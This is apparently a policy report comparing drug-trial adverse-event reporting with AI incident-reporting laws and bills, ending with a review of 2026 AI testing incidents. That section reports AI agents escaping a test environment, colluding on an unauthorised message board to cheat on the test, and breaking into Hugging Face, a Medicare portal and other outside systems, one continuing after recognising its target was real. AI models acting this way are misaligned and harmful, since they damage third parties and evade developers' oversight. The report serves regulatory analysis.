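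A single case also seldom shows what caused the event. If a man with lung cancer develops pneumonia during a trial, the cause may be his cancer, his chemotherapy, the new drug or an ordinary infection. Byatt, Mileham and colleagues report in *Assessing an ASCO Decision Aid for Improving the Accuracy and Attribution* that investigators often wrongly classify events as serious or wrongly attribute them to the drug. Investigators pass these errors to the sponsor, which then sends on more uninformative reports.

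The sponsor could correct them, since the US rule gives it the final say on causation. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2016), a project partly funded by the FDA, looked into why sponsors often don't. In November and December 2014 it surveyed 28 sponsor representatives and 201 investigators and other trial staff working on cancer drugs, and interviewed 20 people. Some sponsors did not want to contradict the doctor, who knew the patient better. Others worried how it would look in court if investigators had marked many cases as related to the drug and the company had marked few. Sponsors also feared that reporting less would bring inspections.

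Differences between national rules add to the problem. In the EU, a sponsor cannot overrule an investigator who suspects the drug caused an adverse event, so a company running one trial in both the EU and the US may find it simplest to send the same cases to everyone. Safety software can route reports according to each country's rules, but some sponsors in the survey found this hard to set up.

### The audit of 2015 reports

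The best-known measurement comes from *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow, Casak and colleagues, 2016), a study by FDA officials of reports to the agency's office for cancer and blood diseases. From 2006 to 2014, that office received an average of 17,686 rapid reports a year, or about 70 every working day. The officials reviewed a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 and found 22, or 14%, informative.

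Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, gives enough detail to show what was wrong with the others.

| Result of the audit | Reports | Share of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| The brochure or product label already listed the event | About 86 | 54% |
| The report failed the criteria for another reason | About 36 | 22% |
| The report met all three criteria, but the event was an anticipated one | 16 | 10% |
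| The report met all three criteria and was informative | 22 | 14% |

An "expected" event here is one that the brochure lists as an effect of the drug. An "anticipated" event, such as a heart attack in the osteoporosis trial described earlier, is one that some patients would have anyway because of their age or disease.

Only 38 of the 160 reports met all three legal criteria. If sponsors had sent just those, the office would have received about a quarter as many reports, including all 22 informative ones, which would have made up more than half of the total. Most of the uninformative reports were therefore ones that the law did not require sponsors to send.

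The 14% figure comes from a sample of 160, so the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 9% to 20%. Cancer patients are often very ill and have many serious events that the drug did not cause, so the share might be higher in trials of other drugs. The figure is also more than a decade old and is not a reliable measure of report quality in 2026.

Whether a report is "informative" can depend on other reports. An auditor may reasonably judge a single report uninformative, but a fourth similar report can change the meaning of the first three. The sponsor's duty to analyse earlier similar reports reduces this problem if the sponsor submitted or at least kept them.

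### The cost to doctors and ethics committees

The same reports go to the FDA and every participating investigator, and then on to the ethics committees. The FDA tells investigators they should review all the reports they receive (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators*). UC Irvine tells its researchers that the committees must also review all four categories.

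Sending every report to every site multiplies the work. Suppose a drug is in trials at 200 sites and the sponsor sends each site 100 reports in a year. If a doctor at each site spends 15 minutes on each report, the sites together spend 5,000 hours, more than two people's full-time work for a year, not counting committee review. The sponsor does little of this work when it decides to send one more report.

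Trial staff surveyed by CTTI said that processing the reports was a substantial workload. They considered a report useful only if it led to a change in the protocol or the consent form, and they had noticed no real fall in the number of reports over the previous year, although the new rule had been in force since 2011. People annoyed by the reports may have been more willing to respond. CTTI did not know how many people could have responded, so it could not calculate a response rate.

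Many sponsors had begun delivering reports through websites. Perez, Finnigan and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical Trial Electronic Portals for Expedited Safety Reporting*, note that these portals can save time and paperwork. But the investigators in the 2014 survey found sponsors' reporting systems cumbersome, and some sponsors worried that portals masked the over-reporting instead of reducing it.

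A later interview study, *Continued investigator engagement*, asked doctors why they kept running drug trials. Almost two thirds of the active investigators described data and safety reporting as a challenging burden. This burden includes both the forms they fill in and the reports they receive. They accepted that adverse events had to be reported, but some complained that companies asked for information irrelevant to safety.

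Safety reports can also be poor, however many are submitted. Relias Media's *Study finds adverse reports inaccurate in cancer trials* describes a study that compared reports sent to an ethics committee with the patients' original medical records. The reports were too often incomplete or inaccurate, which could delay the discovery of a safety problem.

Since 28 April 2026, sponsors in the United Kingdom have had to report suspected unexpected serious reactions only to the medicines regulator, and no longer to the ethics committee.

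### The 2010 rule and its successors

In 2010 the FDA said that over-reporting under the old rule may have complicated or delayed its detection of real dangers. To reduce uninterpretable reports, which it called "noise", the new rule required a report only when evidence suggested that the drug had caused the event. Commenters had warned that the lower threshold the agency proposed in 2003 would overwhelm investigators and ethics committees and could make them less vigilant.

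The FDA said that the new definition required the same degree of certainty as the old rule, although it sounded stricter, and that sponsors must continue to use their judgement. A cautious company could read this as permission to keep reporting as before. Jarow and colleagues found that the number of rapid reports commercial sponsors sent per IND each year was slightly higher after the rule than before it. The rule's new reporting categories may explain some of the increase, but they cannot explain why sponsors were still sending so many reports of listed events in 2015.

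CTTI describes two companies that did cut their reports to the FDA and US investigators, one by more than 90% within six weeks and the other by between 50% and 80%. Both had teams of doctors review cases, trained staff on how much evidence of causation a report needed, and sent follow-up reports only when there was new information that a recipient could act on. Support from senior managers was essential.

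The companies also treated an event as unrelated to the drug if they had too little information to judge. European guidance takes the opposite approach. The US practice is risky because a company that asks the hospital fewer questions will have fewer cases to report. The rule's requirement to investigate promptly is meant to prevent that. CTTI states how many fewer reports the companies sent, but not whether they missed any dangers as a result.

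The FDA's later guidance put more weight on aggregate analysis. The agency issued general guidance in 2012, then a draft in December 2015 for sponsors running several studies of a drug. The draft recommended that a safety assessment committee compare adverse event rates across treatment groups. It also covered planned unblinding, reporting thresholds, and a written plan for monitoring safety.

In June 2021 a new draft guidance combined the 2012 and 2015 documents. *NEW Draft Guidance*, a presentation by the FDA lawyer Gouge, lists advice on pooling data across studies as one of the additions. The FDA no longer insisted on a particular committee. RAPS's *FDA releases new draft guidance on sponsor role for safety reporting requirements* reports that sponsors could decide who should do the work.

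*Reducing Uninformative IND Safety Reports* (Bonomi, Stuccio and colleagues, 2020) lists serious events that doctors can anticipate in patients with lung cancer and that mean little on their own. With a shared list, each sponsor doesn't have to decide alone that a common complication of the disease belongs in an aggregate analysis.

### The final guidance of December 2025

FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025) replaced the 2012 advice to sponsors. It covers the two parts of the rule that require aggregate data: comparisons between treated and control groups, and increases in the rate of known serious reactions.

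Under the FDA's 2021 draft, the sponsor first identifies which serious events it anticipates in the study population and then analyses them in aggregate. In its notice of the final version, the FDA (2025) does not list removing these steps among the main changes to the draft.

*FDA guidance "Sponsor Responsibilities"* (2025), a post on a biostatistics blog, explains that the sponsor can choose a person, a group or a body such as a data monitoring committee to review the data. The sponsor should record the reviewers' roles in a safety surveillance plan, along with how they will regularly review serious events and the combined data. The post calls the plan mandatory, but the FDA's notice says that the guidance is not binding and that sponsors may use another approach if it satisfies the law. A sponsor still has to report an increase that the rule covers, and will struggle to detect one without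 a plan of this kind.

In the biggest change from the 2021 draft, the FDA revised its recommended methods so that sponsors need to unblind data less often. It also added advice for small programmes and rare diseases, where a sponsor may never have enough patients for a useful comparison.

### Nine heart attacks against three

Suppose that in the imaginary blood-pressure trial, 300 people take the tablet and 300 take a dummy pill. After a year, 9 people in the treated group (3%) and 3 in the control group (1%) have had heart attacks. People with high blood pressure have heart attacks even without the drug, so no single case is reportable, assuming none has an unusual feature pointing to the drug. The sponsor still has to decide whether to report the difference between the two groups.

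Chance might explain the 9-to-3 split. If the tablet had no effect, each of the 12 heart attacks would have been about equally likely to occur in either group. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would then be about 0.14 by an exact test.

Researchers often treat a result as convincing only if this probability is below 0.05, so the difference, at 0.14, would fail the usual test. But that test is meant to keep researchers from claiming an effect too readily, and the reporting rule requires only evidence of a possible harm, well short of proof. Failing the test also does not show that the tablet is safe, because the data are compatible with a tablet that makes heart attacks slightly rarer and with one that makes them about eleven times as common.

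Waiting for more data can expose more people to harm. If the trial doubled in size and the rates stayed the same, the split would be 18 to 6 and the probability would fall to about 0.02, but nine more people taking the tablet would have had heart attacks.

The sponsor must also consider how many other comparisons it has made. If it compares 20 unrelated kinds of event and treats every p-value below 0.05 as a warning, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 64%. But an imbalance of 9 against 3 should worry the sponsor more if the tablet also damaged the hearts of dogs, or if a similar drug is known to cause heart attacks. No formula combines these considerations. In the CTTI survey, sponsors said one barrier to following the rule was the difficulty of deciding when such an imbalance becomes reportable.

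Sponsors can avoid some unblinding by first comparing the total for both groups with a prediction, though the prediction has to be good. Here the sponsor would see 12 heart attacks among 600 people, or 2%. If earlier studies of similar patients had led it to predict 1%, it would have expected 6. The chance of seeing 12 or more would then be only about 0.02, which is a good reason to have someone look at the groups separately. If it had predicted 2%, the total would seem normal and the sponsor might miss the uneven split.

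Aggregate analysis is even less useful in a Phase 1 trial with 20 people and no control group. The sponsor of such a trial still has to judge individual cases, however weak the evidence.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

The argument for fewer rapid reports is that reviewers have limited attention. A reviewer who must read about six uninformative reports for every useful one may overlook the useful one or reach it late. According to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*, Jarow complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often. The audit supports him on one important point, since every informative report met the legal criteria.

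Those who prefer more reports can point to fialuridine, where doctors had another explanation for each of the early deaths. If sponsors report only cases they think the drug caused, misjudging the cause also keeps the evidence from the regulator. Angelotta, Dorr and Bennett wanted more evidence that sending fewer reports to ethics committees would not harm patients (*Reporting only unanticipated AEs trial drugs would reduce IRB workload*, an older commentary).

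The audit cannot settle this disagreement because it sampled only the reports that sponsors sent. A regulator can measure over-reporting from its own files but finds missing reports only through inspections, so over-reporting may look like the larger problem just because it is easier to count.

Trial staff worry about both over-reporting and under-reporting. Thompson, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making*, held four focus groups between July 2024 and March 2025 with 23 people from 10 of the UK's 52 registered academic trials units. One participant said that collecting everything produces "loads and loads of noise" in which people can miss what matters. Another suspected that units might be seriously under-reporting because doctors tend to tick a box saying that an event was unrelated. Participants also said that two nearly identical trials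 could report very differently.

The study was small, drew mainly on people who work on cancer trials, and came before the new UK law took effect. It cannot show how common over-reporting or under-reporting is. But it suggests that the uncertainty behind over-reporting persisted long after the 2015 audit, at least in Britain, and that it can lead other staff to report too little.

A regulator can set different thresholds for different kinds of report. It can restrict rapid reports to cases with some evidence of causation and also collect a cumulative list of serious events, as both fialuridine inquiries recommended. The rapid reports then stay few enough to read, while the list preserves cases that someone may have misjudged. A danger that appears only in the list takes longer to find, and the arrangement works only if someone analyses the list.

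Better data should help with that. In 2017 Meredith Chuk of the FDA said that digital reports would help the agency detect real dangers and identify uninformative submissions, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*. Now that commercial sponsors file structured reports, the FDA could repeat the 2015 audit on a much larger sample. To estimate how many cases sponsors miss, the agency would also have to compare those reports with patients' medical records at the trial sites.

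## What must AI developers report before a model is released?

State laws in the United States already require AI developers to report some incidents with models they have not yet released, but mostly only after someone has been hurt. Two bills in Congress would require reports of dangerous behaviour, and one of them would also require reports of dangerous abilities, even if nobody was harmed. Drug rules similarly require sponsors to report worrying findings from animal studies. A presidential order invites AI developers to show the government a model before release, but they can decline.

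### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the research group METR, list four kinds of **critical safety incident** that developers must report:

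- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model subverts its developer's controls by deception.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. By comparison, a drug sponsor may have to send a rapid report if one patient is hospitalized overnight.

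The policy analyst Justine Gluck describes the third kind of incident more broadly in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, including loss of control that causes only property loss. Kodama and Chen mention only death and injury. This difference matters for a model that breaks into someone else's computers, because it can do expensive damage without hurting anyone.

Deception is the only reporting trigger that clearly does not require harm. The incident must still show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and behaviour in a test designed to elicit deception does not count. For example, a developer does not have to report that a model switched off its monitoring in a scenario built to test whether it would, but may have to report it if the model did so while helping staff write software. The drug rules contain a similar exclusion for endpoints, which are the outcomes,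 such as deaths or heart attacks, that a trial is designed to measure.

The duty also applies to unreleased models. The reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" and to state whether the incident was associated with internal use.

The developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident to report it. The reporting section leaves unclear whether the 15 days start when an engineer notices something odd or when the company concludes that the event meets the definition. The US drug rule has the same ambiguity about when a sponsor's 15 days begin. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

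Ordinary reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services, which must review them and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the office must produce an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information. The reporting section does not give the office power to demand more data or stop anyone from using a model. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, whereas a drug sponsor must send a follow-up.

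Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. Quarterly summaries are more frequent than a drug sponsor's annual report but harder to check, because they contain the developer's conclusions about risk and the law does not require anything like the sponsor's list of deaths to compare them with.

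The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. According to the passage that Kodama and Chen quote, only large developers face this penalty for failing to report, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty. The act also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, which gives the state another way to learn of incidents that a company has hidden.

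### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so it also covers incidents from internal use, but in most cases an incident counts only if it involves death or injury. Gluck notes that the Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and that it exempts universities' academic research.

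The main change is the deadline, which is 72 hours from when a developer determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. The wording of the US drug rule allows sponsors to gain time by postponing a decision, and the second starting point makes this harder. The limit is 24 hours when there is imminent danger to life, as it is in California.

Reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, which can pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The attorney general can ask a court for an injunction or a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These powers are for enforcing the act and do not include a general power to suspend a dangerous model, comparable to the FDA's power to suspend a trial.

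Because the two states define incidents the same way, a company operating in both will have to meet New York's deadline starting in January. It can then send California much the same report 12 days before California's deadline.

Illinois has its own frontier-safety statute, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill discussed below (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "closely related".

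### The European Union

Signatories to the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. They have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. It is doubtful that any of this applies before a model reaches the market. The code covers some work before release, such as evaluation by outsiders, but the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as Kodama and Chen quote it. A developer could argue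 that the act therefore doesn't cover an incident during the testing of an unreleased model. The argument is weaker if staff already use the model for ordinary work, since that is hard to describe as prototyping.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It keeps California's four kinds of incident but, unlike California, does not require death or injury for two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control would count. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds therefore require no harm.

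Incidents during internal use would count, and the report would have to identify them. The exclusion for tests designed to elicit bad behaviour applies only to the deception trigger. A model's escape from its test environment might therefore be reportable as a loss of control even if the testers had been trying to provoke it. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could claim that it never lost control of a model because it could have switched the model off at any time.

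The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it had occurred. An earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, allowed 15 days. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

Reports would go to a new under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department, who would have to review each one. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them too. A developer that broke the reporting rules, for example by filing a report late, would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

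Large developers would also send the under secretary a summary of risks from internal use every three months. They could change that schedule only with the under secretary's agreement, whereas in California the developer decides. The bill defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

The very largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures, including those for internal use. At least every six months, that body would send its findings to the government and the company at the same time. A drug trial's data monitoring committee, by contrast, usually advises only the sponsor. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident, much as the FDA can ask a sponsor for more data after a safety report.

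#### When the government could stop a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. This power is the closest thing in these proposals to a clinical hold, because it could apply to a model that only the developer's staff are using. Like a partial hold, an order could cover only certain uses or people.

To suspend a model under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would need to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of the kind that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The threshold for a clinical hold is much lower. The FDA can impose one merely because it has too little information, which would not be a ground for suspending a model. Many reportable incidents would therefore not be serious enough to justify a suspension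 order.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional AI order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. A clinical hold, by contrast, stays in place until the FDA lifts it. An AI developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

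Anthropic has given members of Congress a private draft bill under which developers would report major incidents to the Commerce Department. The department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown and would require incident reports within 15 days. The bill is much weaker on events before release because, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach began inside a structured test of an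 unreleased model, so the bill's reporting duty would probably not have applied to it.

#### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still listed it as pending there in September. Supporters hoped for a hearing in November, but there is no sign that one took place. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), published on 29 November, describes a new outline of the bill and mentions no hearing.

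Trahan released that outline on 19 November, without a full text. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for incident reporting, a clause aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Under the outline, state laws that give more protection than federal law would remain in force.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

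Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The Democrats won the House in November, so the revised version may do better in the next Congress than the original did in this one.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a separate bill in June that deals only with reporting. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as H.R. 9477, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The secretary of commerce would decide which models the bill covers, based on their capabilities or other thresholds.

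The triggers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) are the broadest in any of these texts. They include:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to a system;
- theft of a model's weights, a credible attempt at theft, or behaviour suggesting that the model is trying to copy them out without authorisation;
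- abilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- evidence that a model, unprompted, can greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious consequences;
- near misses, in which only luck or someone else's action prevented serious harm.

Two of these resemble the drug rule on animal and laboratory findings, because a test result alone could require a report. Suppose a developer finds in April that its new model can break into industrial control systems, and plans to release the model in June. The finding is not an incident under SB 53, although it may appear in the next quarterly summary. Moran's bill would require the developer to report it within 7 days, before the release.

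The near-miss trigger has no close equivalent in the drug rules. If a model sends a destructive command to a hospital's computers and the command fails only because the computers are offline for maintenance, the developer would have to report the incident. The trigger would not apply if the developer's own safeguards blocked the command.

Behaviour in a test is exempt from the trigger on evading oversight only if the test was designed to elicit the behaviour and was its sole cause, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. The last condition is sensible because a test is often the best evidence of how a model will behave later. But it leaves the developer to judge whether its own test was realistic, and a developer could avoid reporting by deciding that it was not.

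The 7 days would start when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. The secretary would set a shorter limit for imminent or continuing dangers, and would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of such cases within 48 hours. Developers would also have to send further material information as it became available.

#### What Commerce could do with a report

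The bill would let the Commerce Department demand records, issue subpoenas and fine a developer up to $2 million a day for breaking the reporting rules, but it gives the department no power to suspend a model.

It would also bar anyone from using a report as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer, and bar governments from using the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty. People could still sue using evidence they had obtained independently. These protections go well beyond the US drug rule, under which a safety report is not an admission of fault but can still lead the FDA to impose a clinical hold.

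The bill lets agencies use reports to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. If an agency used another law to restrict a model on that basis, the developer might argue that the bill forbids this kind of regulation. It is unclear from the text which side would win.

Moran's bill is probably the most likely to produce the flood of uninformative reports that the FDA has struggled with. It would require developers to report a model evading oversight even when the behaviour is neither serious nor new. A company may have thousands of copies of a model working at once, and some may often try to get around a restriction on which files they can open. Developers would have an incentive to report all of these cases, because each omission could be expensive and reporting would not create evidence against them. The bill tells the secretary to minimise "undue reporting burden", and regulations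 could set a threshold or let companies report minor cases in batches. Without such a rule, the department might receive many reports of harmless workarounds and have trouble finding the dangerous ones.

### Voluntary access before release

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to CQ-Roll Call reporter Mollenkamp. Developers can give the agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before its release.

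Under this arrangement, an incident does not trigger a duty to report, and there is no reporting deadline. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not require approval before release. Because the White House has not published its framework, outsiders cannot tell whether participating companies are asked about incidents during internal use.

Government testers with access to a model can discover a dangerous ability that the developer missed or played down, whereas a report contains only what the developer noticed and chose to include. But a test in the last month before release will not show what the model did on the developer's computers earlier, unless the testers also see the records. For investigational drugs, the FDA has both reports and access to the sponsor's files.

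### One break-in under each set of rules

Suppose an unreleased model is helping a developer's staff write software. It finds a password in a file, uses it to enter a supplier's server without permission, and deletes the log that recorded the login. Repairs cost $40,000, and nobody is hurt. An engineer discovers this at 10 a.m. on Wednesday 6 January 2027. For comparison, assume that the three federal bills are also in force and that the model is large and capable enough for all of these rules to apply.

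| Rule | Must the developer report? | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Only if the deleted log shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Thursday 21 January |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same test | Saturday 9 January, 10 a.m. |
| EU code of practice | Doubtful, because the model is not on the market | 5 days if it is a reportable cybersecurity breach |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as a loss of control | Saturday 9 January, 10 a.m. |
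| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, because the model gained unauthorised access | Wednesday 13 January |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, because the developer does not offer the model to others | – |

Under the two state laws, whether the developer must report the deleted log depends almost entirely on how the developer interprets it. The company might reasonably call it a minor fault in a model that was trying to finish a task, or it might see the first sign that the model hides what it does, which would be much more worrying in a more capable successor. If a rule required a report in either case, someone outside the company could compare this incident with similar ones elsewhere.

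### The AI rules beside the drug rules

Several of the AI deadlines match those for drugs. SB 53 allows 15 days, as do the US and EU drug rules for reactions that do not threaten life. The AI Incident Reporting Act allows 7 days, which is the limit in the drug rules for deaths and life-threatening reactions. This may be a coincidence, since one week and about two weeks are natural choices for any reporting law. The reporting provisions of SB 53 and Moran's bill also do not mention drugs.

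There is better evidence that AI laws borrow from one another. Gluck reports that amendments brought New York's act closer to California's SB 53, and Baker Botts finds language from the California law in Anthropic's draft.

The drug rules also reserve the short deadline for the most serious cases. The EU code for AI allows 2 days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure but 10 days to report a death, while a drug sponsor has 7 days to report a death.

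| Rule and status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Internal use and testing | Deadline | Recipient | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug rule, in force | Serious, unexpected suspected reactions; findings of significant risk; more frequent known reactions | Covers trials | 7 days from receipt if fatal or life-threatening; otherwise 15 from determination | FDA and all participating investigators | Demand data, inspect, suspend or end the trial |
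| EU drug rule, in force | Suspected unexpected serious reactions | Covers trials | 7 or 15 days from awareness | EudraVigilance, then member states | Request information; each state can change or stop trials on its territory |
| SB 53, in force | Four kinds of incident, most of them requiring harm | Covered, except deception in tests designed to elicit it | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | California Office of Emergency Services | Review reports and pass them on |
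| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | New York Department of Financial Services | Pass reports on, including to the attorney general |
| EU code of practice for AI, in force | Serious incidents | Doubtful before market placement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office | Enforce the AI Act |
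| FRONTIER Act, under revision | Four kinds of incident, three of them without harm | Covered, except deception in tests designed to elicit it | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Commerce Department; states that opt in | Order an assessment of the largest developers; suspend a model if catastrophe is imminent |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, in committee | Dangerous behaviour, abilities and near misses | Covered, with a narrow exemption for some tests | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; sooner if danger is imminent | Commerce Department | Demand records and fine late reporters; no power to suspend |
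| Executive Order 14409, voluntary | None; developers offer access | Up to 30 days before release | None for incidents | Federal agencies | Test the model |

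## How would the drug rules have classified the AI testing incidents of 2026?

Applied to AI, the drug rules would probably have required reports on all three of the best-known AI testing incidents of 2026, although the one involving an Australian government website is a closer call. OpenAI would have missed the 15-day reporting deadline in the Australian case by at least two weeks, counting from when it became aware of the incident. In the other two cases, the developers publicly disclosed the incidents within about a week of discovering what their models had done. However, Anthropic made its discovery up to three months or more after the event, and OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks.

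### What happened, and who knew

#### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. One was a research model it did not intend to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools) got out of their isolated test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently looking for answers to the test. They ran commands on 41 parts of its live service, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

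OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour at its premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 joined the attack.

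Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose model. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. OpenAI began investigating after an internal alert on 19 July, and on 20 July its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored. They told Hugging Face that day, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

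#### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent's task was to research medical spending, not to hack anything.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the rest from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

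OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

#### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, with the earliest incident in April.

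Each model had been told to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network, and told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

| Model | What it did to outsiders | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Extracted credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
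| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials to go further | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into one company's internet-facing application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July, when it was still trying to reach one of the organisations. The other two had not noticed the break-ins.

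### Did the model cause the harm?

If the AI version of an adverse event covers any harm to people or computer systems while a model is in use, all three incidents qualify.

The causal link is much clearer in these incidents than in most drug trials. OpenAI and Anthropic had records of what their agents did, and OpenAI could match the credentials its agents held with those missing from Hugging Face. Neither developer would have needed to compare treated and control groups to show a reasonable possibility that its model was the cause.

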